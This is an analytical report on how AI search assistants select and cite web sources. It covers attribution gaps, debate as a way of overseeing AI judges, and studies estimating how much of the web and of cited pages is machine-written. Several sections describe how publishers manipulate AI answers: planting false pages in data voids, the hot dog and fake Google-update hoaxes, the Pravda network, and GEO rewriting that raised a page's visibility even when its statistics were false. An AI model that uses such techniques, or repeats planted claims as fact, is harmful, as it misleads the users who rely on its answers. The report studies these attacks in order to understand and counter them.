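Under DR Tulu's formula, adding one of the other seven studies to the same claim could reduce the claim's support from full to partial, and its score from 1 to 0.67. The agent could avoid this by describing the seven studies in a separate sentence, which would get full marks for support. But it would gain little unless the rubric included a criterion for contrary evidence. Shao and colleagues list selective citation among the risks of systems like theirs.

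In *The attribution crisis in LLM search results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the "attribution gap", which is the number of relevant pages an assistant reads minus the number it cites. They used about 14,000 records of real conversations from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. Perplexity's Sonar visited about ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four. Google's Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers, and in 34% it had not explicitly fetched any web page. Using a statistical model, they estimated the gap at about three pages for an average question to either system.

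OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to have almost no gap, but Strauss and colleagues think this is because its records listed only some of the pages it had read. A company can therefore improve its result on this measure by disclosing less. All these models are now old, so the figures may not describe their successors.

Strauss and colleagues were mainly concerned that publishers get no credit for pages that assistants use. A gap between the pages an assistant reads and those it cites does not prove cherry-picking, because an assistant that reads ten pages with the same information has no need to cite them all. Detecting cherry-picking would require comparing the content of the uncited and cited pages. On identical questions, assistants added between 0.19 and 0.45 citations for each extra relevant page they visited. The researchers take this variation as evidence that the gap depends on how companies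 design their systems instead of on technical limits.

One remedy is to have the judge evaluate everything the agent retrieved. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) proposes reward models that do so with a six-level decision tree. The paper points out that citation support does not establish whether sources are independent or whether an answer handles conflicting evidence properly. Such a judge could notice the seven missing studies, provided the agent had opened them.

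### Showing the judge both sides

OpenAI and DeepMind suggested using debate to counter cherry-picking. Two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge. In the supplement example, the second model would win by quoting the seven studies that the first left out. Menick and colleagues add that debate could help with claims that no single quote can establish, such as "No US President was ever an AI researcher". If an opponent looks for a counterexample and can't find one, that is some evidence for the claim.

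Experiments on debate have had mixed results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people debate questions about a long story, and the judge could read only the passages the debaters quoted. Judges chose the correct answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one.

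An earlier experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), found no benefit from debate. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with language models as judges. Debate worked better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but results on other tasks were mixed.

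In the reading comprehension experiments, both debaters quoted from a single story, and the judge could take everything in it as true. The judge had to work out which quotes mattered, but not whether to trust the source. On the web, each debater can look for a page that supports its side, so the judge has to compare sources.

Debate doesn't remove the selection problem either. Suppose each side presents its best-looking page, and the pages vary as in the first example. The average page is equally good on both sides, but one side has 64 pages to choose from and the other has four. The first side's page will look about 3.3 points better than average and the second side's about 1.5. Half of the gap between the two pages is error, so the judge will tend to overrate the side with more pages.

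Debate over retrieved passages is also limited to documents that the system has already fetched, as *EchoSpec* (2026) points out. If the first search returns ten articles repeating the same mistake, neither debater has anything to correct it with. *EchoSpec* reports that search agents tend to accept repeated claims because they stop searching too soon, and that training that rewards only the final answer makes this worse. Its method trains the agent to keep checking beyond the first results and to decline to answer when evidence is missing. Debaters could also run new searches, but they would still need a search engine that ranks the correct page high enough for them to find.

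## How search-optimised pages come to be cited

A debater or a research agent can quote only pages that its search engine finds, and many publishers write their pages to be found. *Search engine optimisation* (SEO) means adjusting pages to rank higher in search results. *Generative engine optimisation* (GEO) is a newer practice, which means adjusting pages so that chatbots and AI search services cite them. A *search-optimised page* is one written mainly for either purpose. Such a page can be accurate and honest, as when a plumber rewrites his website so that chatbots can find his opening hours.

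Before a published page is cited, the search engine has to store a copy of it, match it to someone's question, and rank it high enough to pass it to the model. The model then has to use it in the answer. All of this is easier for a page with little competition.

### Data voids

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) explains that a *data void* is a topic that high-quality sources cover poorly. Researchers first used the term for search engines. A question about vaccine safety brings up thousands of good pages, but a question about which journalist can eat the most hot dogs may bring up only one. A model that answers from the search results then has nothing to compare that page with.

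Some questions have few good pages answering them because they are obscure or because the event is only hours old. Questions with a false premise also have few, since hardly anyone publishes a page to say that something did not happen. For example, GopherCite, a language model that supports its answers with quotes from sources, answered that drinking Red Bull gives you wings. A publisher can also create such a gap on purpose by inventing a name or an event that no other page will mention.

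Reputable publishers often restrict AI crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI products, because they want payment or visitors in return for their work. This can widen the voids. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, found that sites which block Google's AI crawler were significantly less likely to appear as sources in AI Overviews, even though AI Overviews could still access their content.

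### From ranking to citation

Traditional search engines rank a page partly by its backlinks, links from other sites that work roughly as recommendations. A new page has none, so on a popular question it normally ranks far below established sites. In a data void, where few or no other pages address the question, it may rank first.

AI search also draws on different pages from ordinary search. Grossman and colleagues put 11,500 queries to Google in December 2025 and compared its ordinary results with the sources of its AI Overviews and of Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each query they divided the number of pages in both lists by the number in either. The average for ordinary results and AI Overviews was 0.18, about the score for two lists of ten pages that share three. The ordinary results were significantly more likely to include popular websites and those of governments and universities. A page that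 ranks poorly in ordinary search may therefore still be used as a source for an AI answer.

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced GEO in a paper of the same name, which studied what happens once a page has reached the model. They took the top five Google results for each question and had GPT-3.5 write an answer with citations. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model edit it in one of nine ways, and generated the answer again.

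They measured a page's visibility by the length and position of the sentences that cited it:

visibility = sum of (w × e^(−p/n)) / W.

Here w is the number of words in a sentence that cites the page, p is the sentence's position, n is the number of sentences in the answer and W is the number of words in the answer. If a sentence cites several pages, they share its words equally. The exponential term gives more weight to early sentences, which people are more likely to read, so the first sentence of five counts more than twice as much as the last. The researchers then scaled the scores so that they added up to 100% across all the pages cited in an answer.

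| Edit to the page | Visibility (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | |
| Quotations added | 27.2 | +41% |
| Statistics added | 25.2 | +31% |
| More fluent wording | 24.7 | +28% |
| Citations of sources added | 24.6 | +27% |
| Technical terms added | 22.7 | +18% |
| Simpler language | 22.0 | +14% |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3 | +10% |
| Unusual words added | 20.5 | +6% |
| Words from the question repeated | 17.7 | −8% |

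Repeating the words of the question, an old SEO trick called *keyword stuffing*, did slightly worse here than leaving the page alone. The most successful edits added quotations, statistics and other things that careful writers use. But the visibility score doesn't depend on whether an added statistic is true. One edited page claimed "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade", and its visibility rose by 65.5%.

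Wan and colleagues found that adding references to a paragraph did not make models side with it. They recorded which side of a question the answer took, whereas Aggarwal and colleagues recorded how much of the answer cited a page, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Adding statistics to a page may increase how much of the answer cites it without changing the answer's conclusion.

Aggarwal and colleagues also edited all five pages at once to see what would happen if every publisher used GEO. Adding citations raised the visibility of the fifth-ranked page by 115% and lowered that of the top-ranked page by 30%. They welcome this as a chance for small businesses to compete with large ones, but content farms could benefit in the same way. The models they used are long out of date, so the exact percentages now matter less than the method.

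Later tests suggest that publishers can do better than these nine edits. *E-GEO* (2025) tested fifteen rewriting strategies for online shopping on five AI engines. A program that repeatedly improved its rewriting instructions beat all fifteen by a wide margin, and its best instructions shared a strategy that worked across products and engines. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) used a program that learned what content each engine favours and rewrote pages to match. This method also worked for pages that had little visibility.

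*E-GEO* also found a partial defence. When the engine's prompt included a clause flagging questionable content, openly manipulative text counted against a page, and the optimised pages moved closer to ordinary prose. This should help against pages full of boasts, but would probably do little against a false statistic stated plainly.

A page's layout also affects whether it is cited. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) criticises earlier work for changing only the wording, because a model may never receive the relevant passage if the system misreads the page's code or cuts the text to fit the model's input limit.

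Most of these experiments keep the set of retrieved pages fixed, as *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) points out, so they measure only how a page fares after the search engine has found it. A publisher who adds statistics to a page for the reported 31% gain in visibility still has to get the page into the search results. Grossman and colleagues describe the effectiveness of GEO as contested.

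### Invented Google updates and a hot dog contest

In *The AI Slop Loop*, SEO consultant Lily Ray describes asking Perplexity for the latest news about search. The answer included an invented event, a "September 2025 'Perspective' Core Algorithm Update" by Google. Core updates are large changes to how Google ranks pages. Ray knew that Google had not named one in years, and that her inbox would have been full of messages about it if one had just come out.

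Perplexity cited two posts on SEO agency blogs. Ray judged that both were machine-written and that their details were invented. She suspects that a model made up the update in one article and that other sites' automated systems copied and reworded it, though she calls this a working theory and does not identify the first article. ChatGPT and Google's AI products also described the update when asked, and still did so months later. When Ray questioned a model further, its answers seemed to indicate that the update did not exist.

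In January 2026 Ray tested this by publishing a machine-written article on her own blog about another fictitious core update, which Google had supposedly approved "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours AI Overviews presented the update as real, repeated the pizza detail, and linked it to Google's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024. ChatGPT also repeated the story, but noted that it did not match Google's official announcements. Ray deleted the article after other sites began to pick it up.

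Her blog has many backlinks and a good reputation in the industry, so she wondered whether a less prominent site could do the same. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tried it on his personal website, which gets little traffic. He told Scientific American (*The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*) that he wrote an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". It cited a South Dakota contest that never took place and ranked him first. He also listed other reporters, some real (with their permission) and some invented.

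Within a day, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and AI Overviews were repeating Germain's ranking, but Anthropic's Claude did not. One question is too little to conclude much about Claude, which may have searched differently or not found the page. Germain also published a list of traffic police who were good with hula hoops. When his interviewer searched for it during the recording, AI Overviews described a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who does not exist.

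Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take Germain's title with an article about a later contest, but the chatbot still named Germain. He attributes this to his BBC article and several blog posts, which had by then repeated his ranking, even though the BBC article said it was false. If he is right, exposing the hoax helped keep it in the chatbot's answers. Other pages on the subject also existed by the time Notopoulos wrote her article, so hers was not the only one the chatbot could draw on.

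Search Engine Journal points out that none of the companies retrained a model between when these pages were published and when the answers cited them. The false claims entered the answers through retrieval, which can happen as soon as a search engine has stored the page.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that publish pro-Russian articles in bulk. The sites have few human readers. One gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to data that The Decoder quotes. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded that the network's main aim was probably to influence AI systems, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

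The next month NewsGuard published an audit that tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread. NewsGuard reported that the chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33% of their answers (Meduza, *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots*, 2025).

Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its rules for classifying answers. They also say NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and counted answers that described a claim as disinformation together with those that repeated it as fact.

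Researchers ran their own test in April 2025, using 13 English prompts. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three covered false claims that major media had widely debunked, and five closely followed details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. They put each prompt to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, producing 416 answers.

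Only 21 of the answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Nearly all of those 34 came from Copilot, and just four used the link to support the false claim. About a third of the other 30 could still do harm, because they presented the Pravda story as one of several conflicting reports.

The study's best evidence is how the citations were distributed. Fourteen citations came from NewsGuard's prompts, 20 from the prompts that matched Pravda's own details, and none from those about the three widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of prompt, and that data voids explain the pattern better. A later informal retest by a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) found no Pravda citations, though the writer calls it anecdotal.

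Alyukov and colleagues argue convincingly against the idea that the network had corrupted the models' training data, but less convincingly against the idea that it manipulates search. Someone who invents a story about a laboratory in Armenia and publishes it on many sites has created a data void and filled it, and the researchers accept that people can create voids artificially. NewsGuard had accused the network of infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve, so the two sides disagree less about the mechanism than their headlines suggest. Lawfare describes a similar process, in which Russian stories spread through fringe outlets until AI systems that summarise the web reinforce them.

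The disagreement about scale is more important. Alyukov and colleagues are probably right that few people meet these sites in ordinary use, because a person would have to ask a very specific question about a neglected subject and the chatbot would have to handle it badly. They describe their study as preliminary. They ran it on a single day, using only English prompts and models that are now old.

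### Machine-written research papers

People who distrust blogs may still trust research papers, which Google Scholar makes easy to find. Google Scholar chooses what to list mainly by technical criteria, so an unreviewed working paper can appear next to an article from a respected journal, and users cannot filter by peer review.

For *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, Haider and colleagues (2024) searched Google Scholar for two phrases that ChatGPT often produced, including "as of my last knowledge update". They found 227 papers with at least one of the phrases and read them to see whether the authors had acknowledged using ChatGPT. They suspected undeclared and possibly deceptive use in 139 of them.

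Of those 139 papers, 89 were in journals outside the main scholarly indexes, 19 were in indexed journals, 19 were student papers and 12 were working papers. More than half (57%) dealt with health, the environment or computing. Most existed in several copies. The 20 papers on health had 46 web addresses between them, so withdrawing a paper from its journal would not remove it from the web.

The method finds only papers whose authors left a chatbot's stock phrases in the text, and newer models may not produce these phrases at all. The figure of 139 is therefore a minimum for the number of papers with undeclared chatbot text that Google Scholar listed at the time. Because Haider and colleagues selected their sample by these phrases, it cannot show what proportion of papers are fabricated. Undeclared use of ChatGPT also does not prove that a paper's data are false, though the researchers thought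 that almost all of these papers probably contained generated text throughout.

Fabricated papers are a particular problem for research agents that learn to prefer scholarly sources, because a judge that reads only the cited passage would see the same kind of prose as in a real study.

### How common the problem is

Ray, Germain, NewsGuard and the NPR reporters who investigated websites posing as local news all chose questions likely to bring up the pages they were interested in. Their cases show that a false page can reach an AI answer quickly, but not how often this happens to an ordinary user. People who plant a page and get no result also seldom write about it, though Notopoulos did.

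Counts of cited pages are more useful but easy to misread. Germain told Scientific American that in about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cites a company's blog post that ranks the company first. The figure appears to come from a study of over 26,000 ChatGPT sources by Ahrefs, an SEO company. Search Engine Journal describes it as the share of cited pages that were "best X" lists of any kind, including independent reviews as well as lists in which companies rank themselves first. Metehan Yesilyurt, who studies how AI search engines work, openly ranks himself first in *Top AEO/GEO Experts 2026*.

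In March 2026, Peec AI published an analysis of 232,000 citations in which it counted self-promotional lists separately. These lists averaged 3.6% for ChatGPT, 10.3% for Google's AI Mode and 10.4% for Perplexity, all much lower than 44%. Peec AI advises its readers against using them, although it sells a tool for measuring how often AI answers mention a brand and so gains when companies worry about their place in those answers. The count covers one commercial niche, and the rate for medical or historical questions could be very different.

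Ray also quotes an estimate that Google's AI Overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. It is based on a test for the New York Times, in which AI Overviews answered 91% of questions correctly, and on Google's volume of over five trillion searches a year. The estimate assumes that every search produces an AI Overview and is as difficult as the test questions. Grossman and colleagues found AI Overviews for 51.5% of a representative set of real queries, which would roughly halve the total. More importantly, an answer can be wrong for many reasons unrelated to search-optimised pages.

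A proper estimate would require taking a random sample of real questions and finding out who wrote the cited pages and why. None of these studies does this. The share of cited pages written by a language model is a separate question.

### What search companies have changed

Google told the BBC that data voids can lead to lower-quality results and that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing in such cases. Ray replied that the product had already been live for two years. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues found AI Overviews for only 8.1% of trending queries, for which reliable pages may not exist yet. But AI Overviews appeared for 93.8% of political queries, and on sensitive questions like these, the generative engines relied on less credible sources than ordinary search did.

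Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that, by June 2026, Google's spam policies covered attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search results. Google calls this a clarification of rules it already applied to its AI features, according to Dnes.bg's *Разкриха колко лесно се манипулира ИИ на Google, за да разпространява лъжи*, a Bulgarian account of Germain's follow-up article on his BBC investigation. The account adds that people were still using exactly the same techniques. Southern cites a Cornell Tech paper on why such a policy is difficult to enforce at the source.

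Google has also run more spam updates, which are meant to remove spam from its results. *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that, at an event in Europe, Google attributed the increase to the amount of new content and said it was using AI to catch more spam. *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that, in an interview later in October, Google's John Mueller advised publishers against shortcuts such as self-serving lists because the company's systems would eventually detect them.

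OpenAI's models have changed how they search. Ray used a browser extension to watch GPT-5.4, then available only to paying ChatGPT users, answer a question about a real Google update in March 2026. The model went through six rounds of reasoning, added the names of two recognised specialists to its queries, and limited some searches to their pages. The fact checkers did something similar when they left a site to find out who could be trusted. This method works where the model can already name the specialists in a field. Ray estimated that about 94% of ChatGPT's users were on the free tier and did not have that model.

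## How much of the web and of cited pages is machine-written

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) checked 200 web pages that a language model had probably written and found no statement on any of them that the publisher had used AI. Some AI companies watermark or label their models' output, but publishers don't have to keep the marks, so researchers usually have to estimate from the text itself how much of the web is machine-written.

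### How a detector works

A *detector* is a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Its developer trains it on many texts by people and by models until it can tell them apart by their wording. Some differences are easy to see, such as how often em dashes appear. The Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) counted them on pages published since ChatGPT's release and found that the rate rose from about 6 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11 in early 2026. People use em dashes too, so detectors also rely on subtler patterns in word choice and sentence structure.

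Many detectors give each text a score from 0 to 1, and the user chooses a threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. A lower threshold catches more machine-written text but also flags more human writing by mistake. Two error rates describe the result:

- The *false-positive rate* is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags. Specificity is 1 minus this rate.
- The *miss rate* is the share of machine-written texts that it fails to flag. Sensitivity is 1 minus this rate.

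For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), the SEO firm Graphite measured how often three commercial detectors mistake human writing for AI writing and the reverse. It ran Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero on 15,700 articles dated before ChatGPT's release, which people had almost certainly written. Pangram and Copyleaks each flagged 1.8% of them as AI-written, and GPTZero flagged 1.4%. Graphite then had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 write 2,000 articles each. On average, Pangram missed 1.4% of these, Copyleaks 2.0% and GPTZero 0.07%.

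Detectors can do much worse on published articles than on text generated for a test. When Allaham and Diakopoulos tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human-written texts and 200 they had generated with AI, both detectors classified every text correctly. But on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text, Pangram missed 33 (31.4%) and GPTZero missed 32.

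An editor may have reworked some of those articles, making them harder to recognise. But some may not be machine-written at all, since Allaham and Diakopoulos had only the reporting about the websites as evidence. Their counts imply that both detectors classified the same 23 articles as human. If people did write those 23, Pangram missed only 10 of the remaining 82, or about 12%.

### One page in ten

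Pew's researchers took their pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that copies a large part of the public web about once a month. They drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026, 490,000 in all, and ran them through an open version of Pangram.

They flagged every page that scored 0.2 or more, a low threshold meant to include pages that a model had substantially edited as well as those it had written. According to Pew Research Center's account of the method, they also chose it to bring the results close to those of Pangram's commercial detector.

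In Pew's July 2026 sample, 10% of pages reached the threshold. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, 35% did. The first figure is lower mainly because many web pages are older than ChatGPT. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) mentions a 2022 Europol report that estimated AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. Both of Pew's figures are far below that estimate.

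The 35% figure may not hold for all recent pages. Only 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl include a publication date in their code, and these are not a random selection. If 35% of all pages published since ChatGPT's release were machine-written, pages from that period could make up only about a quarter of the July sample without pushing the overall figure above 10%. Sites that date their pages, such as blogs and news sites, may use AI more than others.

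The share also varies greatly with the type of web address:

| Address | Flagged, first half of 2021 | Flagged, first half of 2026 | Pages in the 2026 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.09% | 9.35% | 41,116 |
| .org | 0.83% | 4.59% | 6,363 |
| .edu | 0.57% | 1.03% | 1,571 |
| .gov | 0.41% | 0.76% | 669 |

Since ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, almost all the flags from that year are probably mistakes. On .com addresses such mistakes would explain only about a tenth of the 2026 figure, but on .edu and .gov addresses they could explain about half. The .gov figure also rests on only five flagged pages. It supports the claim that machine-written text is rare on American government sites, but not the claim that its share has nearly doubled.

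The researchers checked 62,370 of the pages with Pangram's commercial detector, which flagged very few pages from before ChatGPT. The two detectors agreed on 96% of pages, but they would often agree by chance because both classify most pages as human. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that allows for this, was 0.61 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Pangram made both detectors, so they may share some errors.

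### Half of new articles

Graphite's estimate is much higher. In the first quarter of 2026, 49.9% of new articles were "primarily AI-generated". The share reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and has stayed near half since early 2025.

Graphite also used Common Crawl, but selected 55,400 pages that were at least 100 words long, had a publication date, were marked as articles in their code, and were either articles or lists such as "ten best laptops". This excludes shop pages, forums, company home pages and most of the other pages Pew counted. It also gives the sample a larger share of the pages that companies produce in bulk to attract visitors from search engines.

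The two studies also define machine-written text differently. Graphite averaged the results from three detectors. With Pangram and Copyleaks, it counted articles that were more than half AI-written. With GPTZero, which classifies whole articles, it counted those labelled "AI" or "Mixed". Pew's threshold of 0.2 would probably catch more lightly edited pages, so the difference in definitions should have made Graphite's figure lower than Pew's. The choice of pages therefore better explains the gap.

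A third study, *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal et al., 2026), falls between the two. It used the Internet Archive and found that about 35% of newly published websites were wholly or partly AI-generated by mid-2025, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. Pew notes that this resembles its own 35% for dated pages, but the match is weaker confirmation than it looks because both studies used a Pangram detector and the Dolezal figure is for a year earlier than Pew's.

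The machine-written share has levelled off in Graphite's data but is still rising in Pew's. Both can be right because Graphite counts each quarter's new articles, whereas Pew samples from everything still online. If half of new articles are machine-written every quarter, machine-written articles will make up a growing share of the whole web as they accumulate. Graphite thinks its share levelled off because publishers found that such articles do badly in search.

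### The pages that assistants cite

Readers and raters see the pages an assistant cites, which are a small and unusual part of the web. Allaham and Diakopoulos collected 712 English-language questions that people had asked AI systems. The health and political questions came from Search Arena, and the environmental ones from a climate science chatbot. They entered each question on the ordinary websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and recorded every source in the answers.

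The 2,848 answers cited 26,266 different sources. A program could extract the text of 19,154 of them, while the rest included PDFs, videos and pages that had since disappeared. Pangram classified 2,916 of the readable sources as "highly likely AI" and 140 as "likely AI", 3,056 in total, or about 16%. Allaham and Diakopoulos left out another 283 labeled "possibly AI" because the label was ambiguous. Including them would have raised the share to 17.4%.

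| Assistant | Sources cited | Machine-written | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 6,007 | 1,614 | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 5,168 | 782 | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 5,636 | 472 | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 10,453 | 765 | 7.3% |

Some of the reported shares differ by up to a percentage point from those calculated from the counts, but the order is the same. More importantly, the shares are not directly comparable with the 16%, because they include sources whose text nobody could check. If 73% of each assistant's sources were readable, as in the whole sample, the machine-written share of readable sources would be about 10% for ChatGPT and about 37% for Copilot.

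Nearly all the machine-written pages came from obscure websites. The 25 most-cited domains received 23.8% of all citations, but the paper puts 97.1% of the machine-written sources outside them. The true figure must be slightly lower, because four of those domains (Reddit, Wikipedia, the medical archive PubMed Central and the publisher Frontiers) had 132 flagged pages, or 4.3% of all flagged pages. Pangram flagged 15 of 1,180 Wikipedia pages but all 62 pages from iere.org and all 41 from biologyinsights.com.

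A list of the worst websites would catch only some of these pages. The 35 domains with the most flagged sources accounted for about a quarter of the total, and most of the other domains had only one each. Raters probably haven't heard of those other domains, and reliability lists probably don't cover them. The top 35 also include established publishers such as the Times of India, where Pangram flagged 35 of the 78 readable pages, so a familiar name doesn't guarantee that a person wrote the article.

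In an earlier study, *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, Graphite turned search keywords from ten categories into questions for ChatGPT and Perplexity. It found that 18% of the articles each assistant cited were AI-generated, compared with 14% of the articles in Google's results from June 2025 and 7% of those ranked first on Google.

Graphite contrasts these figures with its estimate for new articles and concludes that AI-generated content does not perform well in search. That is probably partly true, since the machine-written articles also ranked lower within Google's results. But assistants and search engines can return articles from any year, including those from before ChatGPT, so the machine-written share would be below half even if quality had no effect on what they returned. Graphite also has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises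 companies on how to appear in AI answers, as Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* notes in a report on the firm's later simulations of AI search.

The 18% for ChatGPT need not contradict Allaham and Diakopoulos's 7.3%. Graphite counted only articles and lists, while Allaham and Diakopoulos also counted encyclopedia entries, government pages and other sources that are less often machine-written. The two studies also used different questions.

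Such counts also go out of date quickly. Ahrefs found that ChatGPT cited Reddit in 19.1% of its American answers in March 2026 and in 2.3% in September, while Wikipedia fell from 14.1% to 2.9%, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*. PubMed, an index of medical research, rose from 64th to fourth among the most-cited domains. Since Pangram flagged few of the Wikipedia pages and many of those on obscure sites, such changes could raise or lower the machine-written share.

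The way researchers collect citations can also change the result. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds* describes an attempt to predict ChatGPT's citations from Google results and OpenAI's API. Together, these found only 26.2% of the pages that one version of ChatGPT cited on its website. An audit that uses the API for convenience may therefore measure a rather different set of pages from those cited on the website.

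### Correcting the 16%

A detector's count includes some human-written pages and leaves out some machine-written ones. If the true machine-written share is π, the share that the detector flags is

observed rate = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity).

The first term is the machine-written pages it catches and the second is the human-written pages it flags by mistake. Solving for π gives

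π = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Allaham and Diakopoulos's miss rate of 31.4% gives a sensitivity of 0.686. The detectors' makers report a false-positive rate of roughly 1 in 10,000, which gives a specificity of 0.9999. The corrected share is then

(0.16 + 0.9999 − 1) / (0.686 + 0.9999 − 1) = 0.1599 / 0.6859 ≈ 0.23.

The detector flagged 16% of the cited sources. Since it catches 68.6% of machine-written sources and flags almost no others, about 23% of the cited sources would be machine-written. Out of 1,000 sources, that would be 233, of which the detector would catch 160.

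This correction assumes that all 105 articles in the test were machine-written and that Pangram misses machine-written cited pages as often as it missed those articles. The articles came from sites about news, lifestyle, entertainment and technology, whereas many cited pages are from governments and research publishers. Because the test had only 105 articles, the corrected share could be anywhere from about 21% to 27% through chance alone. The calculation covers only the sources whose text was readable.

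The false-positive rate is uncertain too. Allaham and Diakopoulos found no false positives among 200 human-written texts, but that is too few to distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100. Graphite's estimate of 1.84% for Pangram is far higher than the makers' figure. Graphite's estimate may be too high because it took its old articles from a recent crawl, and a publisher could have rewritten some with AI while keeping the original dates. Pew used pages that Common Crawl had copied before ChatGPT's release, and Pangram's commercial detector flagged very few of them.

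Different assumptions give noticeably different results:

| Assumption about Pangram | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic calculation | 31.4% | 0.01% | 23% |
| Graphite's false-positive rate | 31.4% | 1.84% | 21% |
| The 23 articles that both detectors passed were human-written | 12.2% | 0.01% | 18% |
| Only "highly likely AI" counts as a catch | 44.8% | 0.01% | 29% |
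| Both of Graphite's error rates | 1.4% | 1.84% | 15% |

The "highly likely AI" row matters because Allaham and Diakopoulos were slightly inconsistent. They reclassified most of the "mixed" articles as machine-written when they measured the miss rate, but left "possibly AI" pages out of the 16%. The miss rate for the 16% may therefore be higher than 31.4%. They call the 16% a lower bound, which is reasonable if the detector misses many pages and almost never flags human writing. With Graphite's error rates, however, the corrected share is lower than 16%.

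The formula also lowers Graphite's own figure for cited articles, from 18% to about 14%. Graphite used Surfer's detector, which has a false-positive rate of 4.2% and a miss rate of 0.6%. Two published figures that look almost the same may therefore reflect rather different true shares.

*Intelligence artificielle. Plus de la moitié des sources citées par ChatGPT* (2026), published in September by the French news site Breizh-Info, gives a much larger number. Its headline says that AI reportedly wrote more than half of the sources cited by ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, but names no study. Neither Allaham and Diakopoulos nor Graphite's count of cited articles included Claude or Grok, so the claim matches neither. Graphite's estimate of about half is for new articles, whether or not any assistant cites them. More than half of Allaham and Diakopoulos's readable sources could be machine-written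 only if Pangram missed over two thirds of such pages, about twice its miss rate in their test. Newer assistants might cite more machine-written pages, but without a sample and a method the headline is poor evidence that they do.

### Machine-written pages can be true

None of these figures measures how many cited pages are wrong. A researcher can use a model to translate or tidy up an accurate article, and a detector may flag the result as machine-written. Thomas Germain, by contrast, wrote his article about a hot dog contest himself, and every important claim in it was false.

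Dolezal and colleagues tested whether false claims became more common as the machine-written share of the web grew. A language model picked out up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 people compared them with outside sources. They found no statistically significant relationship between the share of AI text and the share of claims that the evidence clearly refuted.

This is only weak evidence that machine-written text is as accurate as human writing. Each person checked claims from five articles, so the test covered about 250 websites and could easily have missed a moderate increase in errors. The method also ignored claims too vague to check, such as a statement that a supplement "may support overall wellness".

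### Judging a single page

Researchers who know a detector's error rates can correct its count of machine-written pages in a large collection, even if they don't know which pages it got wrong. Pew can also follow a trend with an imperfect detector, provided the detector's errors stay about the same from year to year. A rater can't correct the result for a single cited page this way, and Pew warns against treating the classification of an individual page as definitive.

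Whether a flagged page is actually machine-written depends mostly on the detector's false-positive rate and on how common machine-written pages are in that part of the web. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 university pages are machine-written, and the detector catches 7 of them. With a false-positive rate of 1.84%, it also flags about 18 of the 990 human-written pages, so most of its flags are wrong. With a rate of 0.01%, it would probably flag none of the 990, and almost every flag would be right. The false-positive rate therefore decides whether a flag is worth acting on, even though switching between these two rates changed the corrected share of cited pages by only two percentage points.

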